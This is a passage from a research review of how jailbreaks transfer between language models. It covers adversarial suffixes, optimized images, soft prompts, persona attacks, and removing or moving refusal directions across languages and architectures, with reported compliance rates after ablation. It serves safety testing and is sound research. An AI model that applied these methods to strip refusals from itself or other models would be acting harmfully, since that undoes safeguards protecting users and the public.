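The experiment shows that an attack's success can depend on the combination of language and attack type. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the differences to particular parts of a model or its training, because they tested the models only through commercial interfaces. In other models, Li and colleagues found that disabling neurons identified with typed requests also reduced refusals of harmful pictures, which is evidence against fully separate mechanisms for text and images. Researchers could test this more directly by disabling such neurons in an open model and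 comparing the effect on role-play and image attacks in both languages, with the same bilingual raters scoring every response.

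## Why some jailbreaks work on other models and others do not

Tests of translation, ciphers and images mostly change the form of a request and measure how the same model responds. Researchers can also try the same jailbreak on different models, and published results on whether it still works seem to conflict. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used software to search for adversarial suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. They ran the search on small open models and reported that the suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others.

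In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. separately optimized images to make one vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answer harmful requests. Both groups found that the images had little or no effect on other models. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested text suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent, which cast doubt on the earlier text result.

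### Which models the suffixes reached

Meade and colleagues searched for suffixes on the same combinations of small chat models that had worked best in 2023. They found three suffixes per combination and tried them on 25 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge. Because some models answer harmful requests even without a suffix, they measured the increase in the attack success rate (ASR) and counted any decrease as zero:

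ΔASR = max(0, ASR with suffix − ASR without suffix).

Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. On six other models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average increase was close to zero for every combination. Two other automated attacks showed the same pattern. Those six were the only models in the study whose developers had used preference training for safety.

The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues, they got similar success rates on the four open models that both studies covered. They saw no transfer to Llama 2-7B, for which Zou and colleagues had not reported transfer results. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Meade and colleagues conclude that the two papers disagree mainly because their own covers a wider range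 of models. The 2023 study also scored responses by phrase matching, which tends to overstate an attack's success.

Preference training may not be what protected the six models. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with preference training and one with example answers alone. Suffixes jailbroke both versions about equally easily, but the researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too scarce, for preference training to work properly.

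How reliably a model refuses plain harmful requests is also a poor guide to how well it resists adversarial suffixes. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2-7B on answers from the safety-trained chat version. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models. But after 100 steps of searching for suffixes on each model directly, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 points on the copy and not at all on the chat version.

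### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the difference between text and images. They argue that attacks can be expected to transfer only if they change a model's input, rather than its internal representation of the input. Schaeffer also led one of the two image studies.

Their argument starts with a simplified network that works in two stages. It turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

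f(x) = w·φ(x).

A second network computes exactly the same function but stores the information differently. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

If an attacker changes the input, both networks suffer equally, because they give the same output for every possible input. Now suppose that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ, and the second's by

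(Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ).

The harm is the same only if w·(Qδ) = w·δ. For that to hold for every δ, the two networks would need identical weights.

An attack that changes one network's output can fail on another network that computes the same output from a different representation. Suppose the first network's representation is (a, b) and its weights are (1, 0), so its output is a. The second network could store (b, −a) and use the weights (0, −1), which also gives a. An attacker who adds 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1. In the second network, the same attack changes b, which has a weight of zero, so the output does not change.

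Gupta and colleagues then work out how much harm survives if Q is a random rotation. The most damaging δ of a given size points in the direction of w. The fraction R of its effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, and two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. R is zero on average, so the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is

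E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

The average share of the effect that carries over, in either direction, is about 8% for H = 100 dimensions and 1.2% for H = 4,096, the number in Llama 3-8B. This average halves when H quadruples, which is slower than the exponential decline the paper describes. The chance of a large effect does fall exponentially. For H = 4,096, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than three in a billion.

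The result for inputs is true almost by definition because it assumes that the two networks behave identically. No two separately trained language models behave identically. Llama 2 and Vicuna, for example, can respond differently to the same suffix because they have learned different functions. The argument is therefore better at explaining why attacks on representations fail than at predicting how often text attacks succeed. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

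### Tests on real models

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for a single small change that would make a network misclassify images of one class as another. When they changed the images, the attack worked about as well or slightly less well on the other networks. When they changed the activations at a chosen layer, the attack worked on the source network but much less often on the others. Changes at the first layer sometimes carried over, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there. Optimizing the attack on up to seven networks at once did not help it carry over.

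For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker inserts before a request's token vectors and that don't correspond to any text. A soft prompt fits only models whose token vectors have the same number of dimensions, so they sorted eight models into three groups and tested transfer within each group. The soft prompts almost never made the other models more harmful. However, their success on the models they were developed on varied a lot between runs, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment.

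Gupta and colleagues also tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic collection, in which image attacks had failed to transfer. They searched for a suffix on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14, without any image. Some suffixes succeeded on every request to a model not used in the search, but the same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

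A range from 0% to 100% is consistent with Meade and colleagues' findings, because suffixes can transfer in some cases without transferring reliably. Meade and colleagues asked whether suffixes transfer reliably, whereas Gupta and colleagues asked whether they can transfer at all.

### When representations line up

If jailbreaks fail to transfer because models represent inputs differently, they should transfer between models whose representations match. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saving copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts that worked on one of these models often worked just as well on the others.

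The study compared the models' representations using cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity compares the vectors that two models produce for the same text, coordinate by coordinate. CKA compares how the two models arrange many texts relative to one another, so rotating one model's whole space does not change the score.

| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
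|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent models thus arranged texts in nearly the same way but had almost unrelated coordinates. This is close to the situation in the derivation, and soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independent models, as the derivation predicts.

The matching experiment for images is weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues gave several vision-language models the same 100 pictures and compared the vectors that came out of their projectors. No two models produced similar vectors. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimized a change to the projected vectors directly, the change did transfer. This suggests that the projectors stop image attacks from transferring. But an outside attacker has to supply a picture, and each model's projector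 would convert that picture differently, so the experiment doesn't show that an actual image can transfer.

It is also debatable whether image attacks are attacks on representations. In the derivation, changing an image's pixels changes the input x, and pixel changes did transfer between the image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues count image attacks on vision-language models as attacks on representations because a language model's normal input is text, and an image reaches it as a set of unfamiliar vectors. This seems reasonable for models with an added encoder, but Gupta and colleagues tested no natively multimodal models, such as Chameleon. Rando and colleagues' image attacks also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, and the reason is still a guess.

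The explanation should not apply to ordinary pictures of text, because any model that can read a picture of a typed request receives the same words. Such an attack probably transfers in much the same way as a text attack.

Model families can also split the same text into different tokens. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a revised version of the paper, attributes the transfer of text attacks to a "shared, discrete tokenizer", but Meade and colleagues could not search for suffixes on Llama 2 and Gemma together because their tokenizers don't match. A meaningful sentence keeps its meaning when another tokenizer splits it differently, but a meaningless suffix may depend on its particular tokens. This could explain some failures to transfer between families, but not why suffixes failed to transfer between Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, which share a tokenizer.

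### Similar models have similar weaknesses

Most pairs of models are partly similar. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the final version of their 2025 paper, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) studied how jailbreak transfer between two models depends on their similarity. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to the 313 StrongREJECT requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers.

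To measure similarity, they gave the models the same harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. For every prompt i, they found the k other prompts whose activations were closest. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are those sets of neighbours in models A and B, and there are n prompts, then the similarity is

S(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

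In a February 2026 seminar, Angell (2026) gave n as about 10,000 and k as 100. With k at 100, a similarity of 0.4 would mean that, on average, 40 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Because the measure uses only distances within each model, it can compare models with different tokenizers and numbers of dimensions.

How strongly a jailbreak worked on the source model and how similar the two models were both predicted whether it would transfer. Similarity correlated weakly with transfer across all pairs and more strongly among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but transfer between less similar models varied widely. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer in these model families, but it isn't necessary.

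A listener at the seminar pointed out that the same model before and after refusal training might be an exception, because the two versions would look almost identical on harmless prompts yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such a case could exist, but the study did not test one because all 20 of its models had received safety training. Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama 2-7B is a related case. It came from the same base model as the chat version, but the two differed greatly in their resistance to suffixes.

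### Does similarity cause transfer?

Models in the same family were more similar than models in different families, but they may also share training data and safety methods that give them the same weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses, rather than the similarity itself, might explain why a jailbreak works on both models. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to increase similarity directly through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

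They did this for three pairs of models from different families. They trained each student only on its teacher's answers to harmless requests and on refusals the student itself had written. The refusals were included because fine-tuning on harmless data alone tends to destroy a model's safety training. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma 2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and in the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the main study had a similarity above 0.5. After distillation, jailbreaks that worked on the student were more likely to work on the teacher, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for suffixes that the researchers found by attacking the student. The increase was greater for the larger models.

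For the fixed set, Angell and colleagues took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured transfer as their average success on the teacher. The teacher never changed, so its average response to each jailbreak didn't change. The transfer rate could rise only because a different set of jailbreaks now worked on the student. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on the student and 20 of them also work on the teacher. If distillation teaches the student to resist 50 of the 80 that the teacher resists, the transfer rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the teacher is exactly as safe as before.

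One well-known persona attack asks the model to play an amoral character. Qwen2.5-7B was highly vulnerable to it, with an average score of almost 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.1-8B mostly resisted it. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted the attack much better.

The experiment is good evidence that making two models more alike makes their weaknesses more alike, but not that it makes the teacher easier to attack. The exception is suffixes, because attacking a better imitation produced new ones that were more likely to work on the teacher. However, the experiment covered only three pairs, and distillation changes more than the similarity score, including how the student words its answers, so similarity alone may not be the cause.

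All 20 models were text-only transformers, and none was newer than 2024. The findings may not extend to vision-language models or to models that read bytes. The study also did not isolate the effect of tokenizers, because models from different families differ in their training data and safety methods too.

### Personas, ciphers and suffixes

Whether a jailbreak transfers depends on its type as well as on the pair of models. Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks, which give the model a role or a seemingly good reason to help, transfer far more often than ciphers. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit features that many models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of particular models. Differences in how well models decode ciphers could explain part of the gap.

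Persona attacks don't always transfer, however. The one that Qwen learned to resist was among the most successful in the study, but it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Its success rate also varied more between models than any other attack's, so a persona attack that works almost every time on one model may rarely work on another.

Suffixes are harder to classify, because anyone can type them but they have no ordinary meaning. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes their limited transfer to overfitting, meaning that the search tailors a suffix to the source model's parameters. If that is right, a suffix is an input attack in form but behaves more like an attack on a representation, because the search selects text for its effect inside one model, and the same text may have a different effect inside another.

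Whether a suffix transfers also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which is a property of the request without the suffix. A suffix that fails on one request may therefore work on another. An attack that transfers poorly between models can still work on many kinds of request. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes often worked on new kinds of harmful request when the model stayed the same, at least for models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone.

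Suffixes are now less of a threat than these studies might suggest. Angell said at the seminar that they no longer work well on most models and that persona attacks are probably the most successful type.

It is unclear whether different types of jailbreak have the same effect inside a model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks can weaken jailbreaks from classes with quite different content, which suggests a common mechanism. Angell suspects that the mechanisms differ for at least some classes. Both could be right if jailbreaks weaken refusal in a similar way but rely on different features of the model to do so. A persona attack would then transfer when both models represent the persona similarly, while a suffix attack would transfer only when the same meaningless text happens to affect both models.

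### Transfer within and between families

Knowing how two models are related is more useful for predicting whether a jailbreak will transfer than knowing that they belong to the same family. Models fine-tuned from the same finished model start with identical weights, and in Gupta and colleagues' experiment their representations stayed nearly identical. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model can't have the same weights, even if they belong to the same family.

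This may partly explain why suffixes failed to transfer between Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B in either direction. But the failures from the larger model have a simpler explanation, which is that the suffixes barely worked on that model, so there was almost no effect to transfer. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues found on Llama 2-13B raised its own attack success rate by only 4.0 points on average, or one request out of 25. When they searched on both models at once, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers from either. The Llama 2 result is therefore better evidence that these models were hard to attack with suffixes than that related models have different weaknesses.

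Evidence from fine-tuned models points the other way. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat could predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had never seen. Predictions using activations from about the 15th layer onwards were right at least 75% of the time. This would be less impressive if three quarters of the jailbreaks transferred, because always predicting success would then do equally well. Still, the result suggests that when a company fine-tunes a public model, attackers can practise on the public model even if the company keeps its own version secret.

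Jailbreaks may transfer between model families more often as models grow. Under the Platonic representation hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models get larger, which would fit the tighter correlation that Angell and colleagues found among their larger models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this convergence could eventually let a single attack on representations work on many models.

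The evidence so far doesn't show that convergence between models will make soft prompts transfer. The convergence appears in measures like Angell and colleagues' comparison of nearest neighbours, which would stay the same if someone rotated one model's entire space. Two models could therefore have identical neighbours for every prompt and still use unrelated coordinates, and a soft prompt from one would then do nothing useful in the other. An attacker would first need a mapping between the two spaces, as would anyone trying to move a steering vector. Convergence is a better reason to expect more transfer of persona attacks and other attacks written in ordinary text.

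### What a tester can infer about the target

If an attack developed on one model succeeds on another, the second model has a weakness, however different the two models are. The tester needs a reliable judge of whether the attack succeeded, because Angell and colleagues found that weak judges make attacks seem to transfer more often than they do.

A failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has a certain weakness, and that the attack would reveal the weakness, if it exists, with probability t. After the attack fails, the chance that the weakness exists is

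(1 − t) / (2 − t).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a target model is vulnerable to a kind of attack, and tries an attack of that kind developed on another model. Let t be the chance that this attack works if the target is vulnerable. If t is 0.9 and the attack fails, the chance that the target is vulnerable falls from 50% to 9%. If t is 0.1, it falls only to 47%, so the tester has learned almost nothing. For a persona attack that works strongly on a very similar model, t may well be high. For an image optimized on an unrelated vision-language model, t is close to zero, so if the image fails, that is hardly any evidence that the target is safe from images optimized on it directly.

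Tests can also miss a successful transfer if they sample too few answers. For roughly a quarter of the prompts in Angell and colleagues' data, the scores of the ten answers to the same prompt differed by at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meade and colleagues took one answer per request, with the randomness turned off, so they could have missed models that comply only occasionally.

A report that an attack failed to transfer should include its success rate on the source model, the number of tries on each model and any known relationship between the models. Meade and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many times they ran the search for a suffix, because one lucky suffix can make a method look much more reliable than it is.

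Testing several models with the same set of transferred attacks biases the comparison. A model that resembles the models the attacks were developed on will tend to fail more often than an equally weak model that doesn't, so the second will look safer. Testers who want to rank models by their resistance to suffixes or optimized images should search for attacks on each model separately, using the same amount of computation for each. If they can't because a model is closed, they should treat a low success rate as a minimum estimate of the risk.

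Closed models get some protection because image attacks fail to transfer, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes mismatched internal connections as a natural defense. But this defense works only against attackers without access to the target or a closely related model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can optimize an image on the model itself. If the developer built the model on a public vision-language model and left its encoder and projector largely unchanged, testers should also optimize images on that public model, since an attacker could do the same.

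## Moving refusal directions and steering vectors between models

Soft prompts rarely work outside the model an attacker made them for, because independently trained models store the same information in unrelated coordinates. Researchers who test safety by reading or changing activations face the same problem when they move between models. Comparing languages within one model avoids this problem, because every request ends up in the same coordinates. These comparisons are therefore the simplest test of whether refusal works the same way for different inputs.

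### Adding and removing a direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a model and record the activations at a chosen layer and position. They average each set and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length 1, and the product r̂·x measures how far an activation x lies along the refusal direction. Researchers can then change x in two ways:

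removing the direction: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

adding the direction: x′ = x + α r̂,

where α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, averaging (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Removing the direction moves a harmful request from (4.5, 2) to (0, 2), which sets the coordinate that distinguished harmful requests to zero and leaves the other unchanged. Adding the direction with a strength of 4 moves a harmless request from (1.2, 0.7) to (5.2, 0.7), near the harmful average.

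If removing a refusal direction makes a model answer harmful requests, its refusals depended on that direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. A probe can't establish either, because it shows only that the information is present. Researchers usually repeat the test with a random direction, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model.

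Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in transformers. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with later work that found several independent directions. Both findings can be true if one direction dominates but is not the only one. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) interpret their own direction this way, and they needed a second direction to counter persona attacks on one model.

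### Refusal across languages in one model

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and measured how often models complied with the harmful ones. Llama 3.1-8B initially complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing a direction computed only from English requests raised compliance substantially in every language and model tested. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in nearly all languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2-9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, although in Yoruba its rate fell only from 58% to 28%.

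Translation can weaken refusals even if languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues explain that the directions are nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English. A harmful request in Korean would then move the activations toward refusal, but often not far enough. They measured the separation with silhouette scores, which are higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. This score is a poor predictor of refusals, since Llama refused far less often in Yoruba than in German.

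Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests. The rows are the languages the refusal direction came from, and the columns are the languages of the requests.

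| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high numbers in the last two columns are misleading, because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. In Tajik, no direction could have raised compliance by more than eight points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the change in compliance by the largest rise possible:

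Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before).

Removing the English direction raised compliance with Tajik requests by only seven points, but Δ is (0.991 − 0.920) / 0.080, or about 0.89. The Tajik direction has a Δ of zero on Tajik requests. The Bashkir direction has a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir requests, which means removing it made the model comply less.

The correction also magnifies noise when compliance has little room to rise. In the Tajik-on-Tajik case, the 95% interval for compliance runs from 89.9% to 94.1%, which corresponds to a Δ from −0.26 to 0.26.

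Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal directions is a matter of degree. Directions from languages in which the model usually refuses harmful requests transfer broadly, while those from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably change refusal in any language. The English results support the claim of broad transfer well. The Belarusian results mostly support it, although the Belarusian direction had a Δ of only 0.13 on Bashkir requests.

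The second claim is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63, and produced a Δ of 0.30 in English. Ivanova reports no comparison with removing a random direction, so general disruption to the model may explain some of the increase. Still, the Tajik direction seems weak and unreliable rather than useless.

The directions may also look weak because of how they were measured. A difference of averages can capture refusal only if the model refuses some of the harmful requests, and Qwen refused just 8% of them in Tajik. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, which may have been the wrong layer. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. The experiment used only one model, so the pattern may not hold for others, and no native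 speaker checked the machine translations.

Adding the English direction is more relevant than removing it for a developer who wants to protect speakers of these languages. In Ivanova's test, adding it lowered compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless ones the model would also refuse. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports that English activations restored refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. But transfer failed when the unsteered baseline was below 15% or above 60%, and above 60% steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

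### Copying a vector into another model

Safety directions from two models look unrelated when researchers compare them without translating between the models' coordinates. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared harm probes from Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 and found that every pair was nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.02.

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tried copying a refusal direction directly from the diffusion language model LLaDA to Llama 3-8B, an ordinary transformer that writes from left to right. It produced no measurable change in Llama. In LLaDA itself, removing the direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 99% to 16%. The direction also transferred between LLaDA's two main languages. A direction from English requests lowered the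 safe share in Chinese from 99% to 31%, and one from Chinese requests lowered it in English from 100% to 9%.

Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't fit a map between the two models. A vector transferred without a map would probably also have failed between two ordinary transformers.

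*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested whether the representation of a text in one single-language model could be matched with that of its translation in another, separately trained one. The right match came first 0.2% of the time without a map between the models, and 88.7% of the time with a single rotation as the map.

### Linear maps and rotations

To fit a map, researchers give both models the same texts. Let X_A and X_B hold the activations of models A and B, with one column per text. A general linear map W minimizes

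‖W X_A − X_B‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term, weighted by λ, discourages extreme values. W can rotate, stretch and skew the space. An orthogonal Procrustes map R minimizes ‖R X_A − X_B‖² under the condition that RᵀR = I, so it can only rotate or reflect, and all lengths and angles stay the same. (When the models have different numbers of dimensions, this holds only within the part of the space that the map matches.)

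A general map can make a refusal direction appear to transfer even if the models have little in common. Suppose researchers fit W on harmful and harmless requests, and W carries the average of each group in model A to the average of the same group in model B. Because the map is linear,

W r_A = W mean(harmful)_A − W mean(harmless)_A = mean(harmful)_B − mean(harmless)_B = r_B.

In that case, fitting the map has recovered the target's own refusal direction from the target's data. This can easily happen by accident, because a map between two models with 4,096 dimensions each has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, and a few hundred requests are too few to determine them.

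A rotation has to preserve the distances between all the requests, so it fits well only if both models arrange them similarly. A rotation is therefore a stronger test of whether the models share a representation. But it can turn any one direction onto any other, so lining up a single pair of refusal directions is weak evidence that they do. Researchers also need to test the map on kinds of harm that they left out when fitting it, or fit it on neutral text unrelated to refusal.

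Restricting the map to a rotation seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly, at least for simple concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the vector in each model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Using 56 pairings of language models from different families, they fitted maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. They compared how each mapped vector and the target model's own vector affected about 2,500 other words. In the middle layers, the correlation between these effects was 0.78 with a rotation, about 92% of the 0.85 achieved with the best linear map.

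Murphy and Brostow suggest that normalization is part of the reason. The model rescales each activation to a standard length before most layers use it. Rotating the whole space is compatible with this step, but stretching some directions more than others would change the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that this fixes the angles within each model but doesn't explain why the angles should agree between two models.

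The method also has limits. In image classifiers that had never been trained on text, rotated vectors from language models had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. The maps relied on words that are a single token in all five families' tokenizers, as about a third of the 40,000 most common English words are. A word is also a much simpler concept than refusal, so the method may not work as well for refusal.

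### Probes transfer better than steering vectors

The direction that detects a concept best is often not the one that changes behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the plain difference of averages with probes of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ r,

where Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly that variation counts. Such a probe gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. This makes it a better detector, but pushing a model along w can have less effect than pushing it along r. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the plain difference when the two caused the same disruption on neutral text.

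Probes and steering vectors also need different rules for moving between models. A steering vector is a displacement, so researchers map it forward from A to B. A probe turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe on model B, they can translate B's activation h back into A's coordinates and score it there:

w_A·(M h) = (Mᵀ w_A)·h,

where M maps B to A. The probe that belongs in B is therefore Mᵀ w_A. With a rotation the two rules give the same vector, but with other maps they generally don't.

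Sadeghi and Becker tried this on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3-12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text, which rules out the shortcut in the derivation above. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probe had. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases.

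The gap is less certain than it looks, because nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive under criteria the researchers set in advance. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum, and on a scale that avoids this, probes did better in nine cases instead of eleven. But the result was similar when the researchers tried to make models say "I don't know" more often. Probes for unanswerable questions kept 89% to 96% of their advantage, while steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of their effect.

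### What model stitching leaves behind

Model stitching gives a broader picture of what transfers between models. Researchers join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a learned map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used general internet text to train such maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Probes moved from the smaller model to the larger one were nearly as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself.

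Steering vectors transferred less reliably. The researchers took vectors that make a model answer in a particular language and moved them between Gemma 2-2B and Gemma 2-9B. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

Chen and colleagues also sorted features by whether they respond to a sentence's structure, such as the last comma in a list, or to its meaning. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas features of meaning tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Harmfulness depends on meaning, so the successful transfer of other features is weak evidence that a safety feature will transfer. One likely reason for poor transfer is that the larger model has dimensions with no counterpart in the smaller one, so a linear map from the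 smaller model can't reach them all.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between the vectors that two models use to turn activations into next-token scores, which doesn't require running any text through the models. They used the map to steer Llama 3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models in the same family, including vectors for refusal and sycophancy. The method matches vectors token by token, so the models must share a tokenizer. Chen and colleagues also used only pairs of models that share a tokenizer.

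### Refusal in state-space, recurrent and hybrid models

Bosco and Srinivasan attempted a harder transfer, from transformers to models that combine information across a text differently. A transformer's layers draw on every earlier token, while a state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba keeps a fixed-size running summary and updates it with each token. RWKV-6, a recurrent model, also keeps a running summary but updates it differently, and Zamba2 is a hybrid of the transformer and state-space designs.

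They fitted a rotation between Llama 3.1-8B and each of the other models, and one between Mistral-7B and Falcon-Mamba. They then carried over the transformer's refusal direction and removed it from the target model. As a control, they did the same with a random direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each target answered harmfully, according to a judge model. Zamba2 has two rows because the direction can be removed from two kinds of component.

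| Target | Source | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is strong because removing the model's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, about the same as removing either imported one, while removing a random direction had no effect. RWKV-6 is less convincing because removing a random direction already raised the rate from 3.0% to 32.3%, so general disruption may account for much of the increase. The effect on Zamba2's attention part was too small to be decisive. Only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2 was available to test.

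Bosco and Srinivasan also moved harm probes between models and tested whether the probes detected more than surface wording. They used harmful and harmless requests with matching sentence structures and lengths. A probe using only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54 on these requests, close to chance, while the probe moved from Llama to Falcon-Mamba had an AUROC of 1.00. The moved probe's AUROC fell to 0.33 when they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs of requests.

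The most informative check held out whole categories of harm. On the hardest of these, Falcon-Mamba's own probe fell to 0.78 and the transported probe to 0.75. Across eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99. A map that had only aligned one pair of directions would be unlikely to reproduce this correlation.

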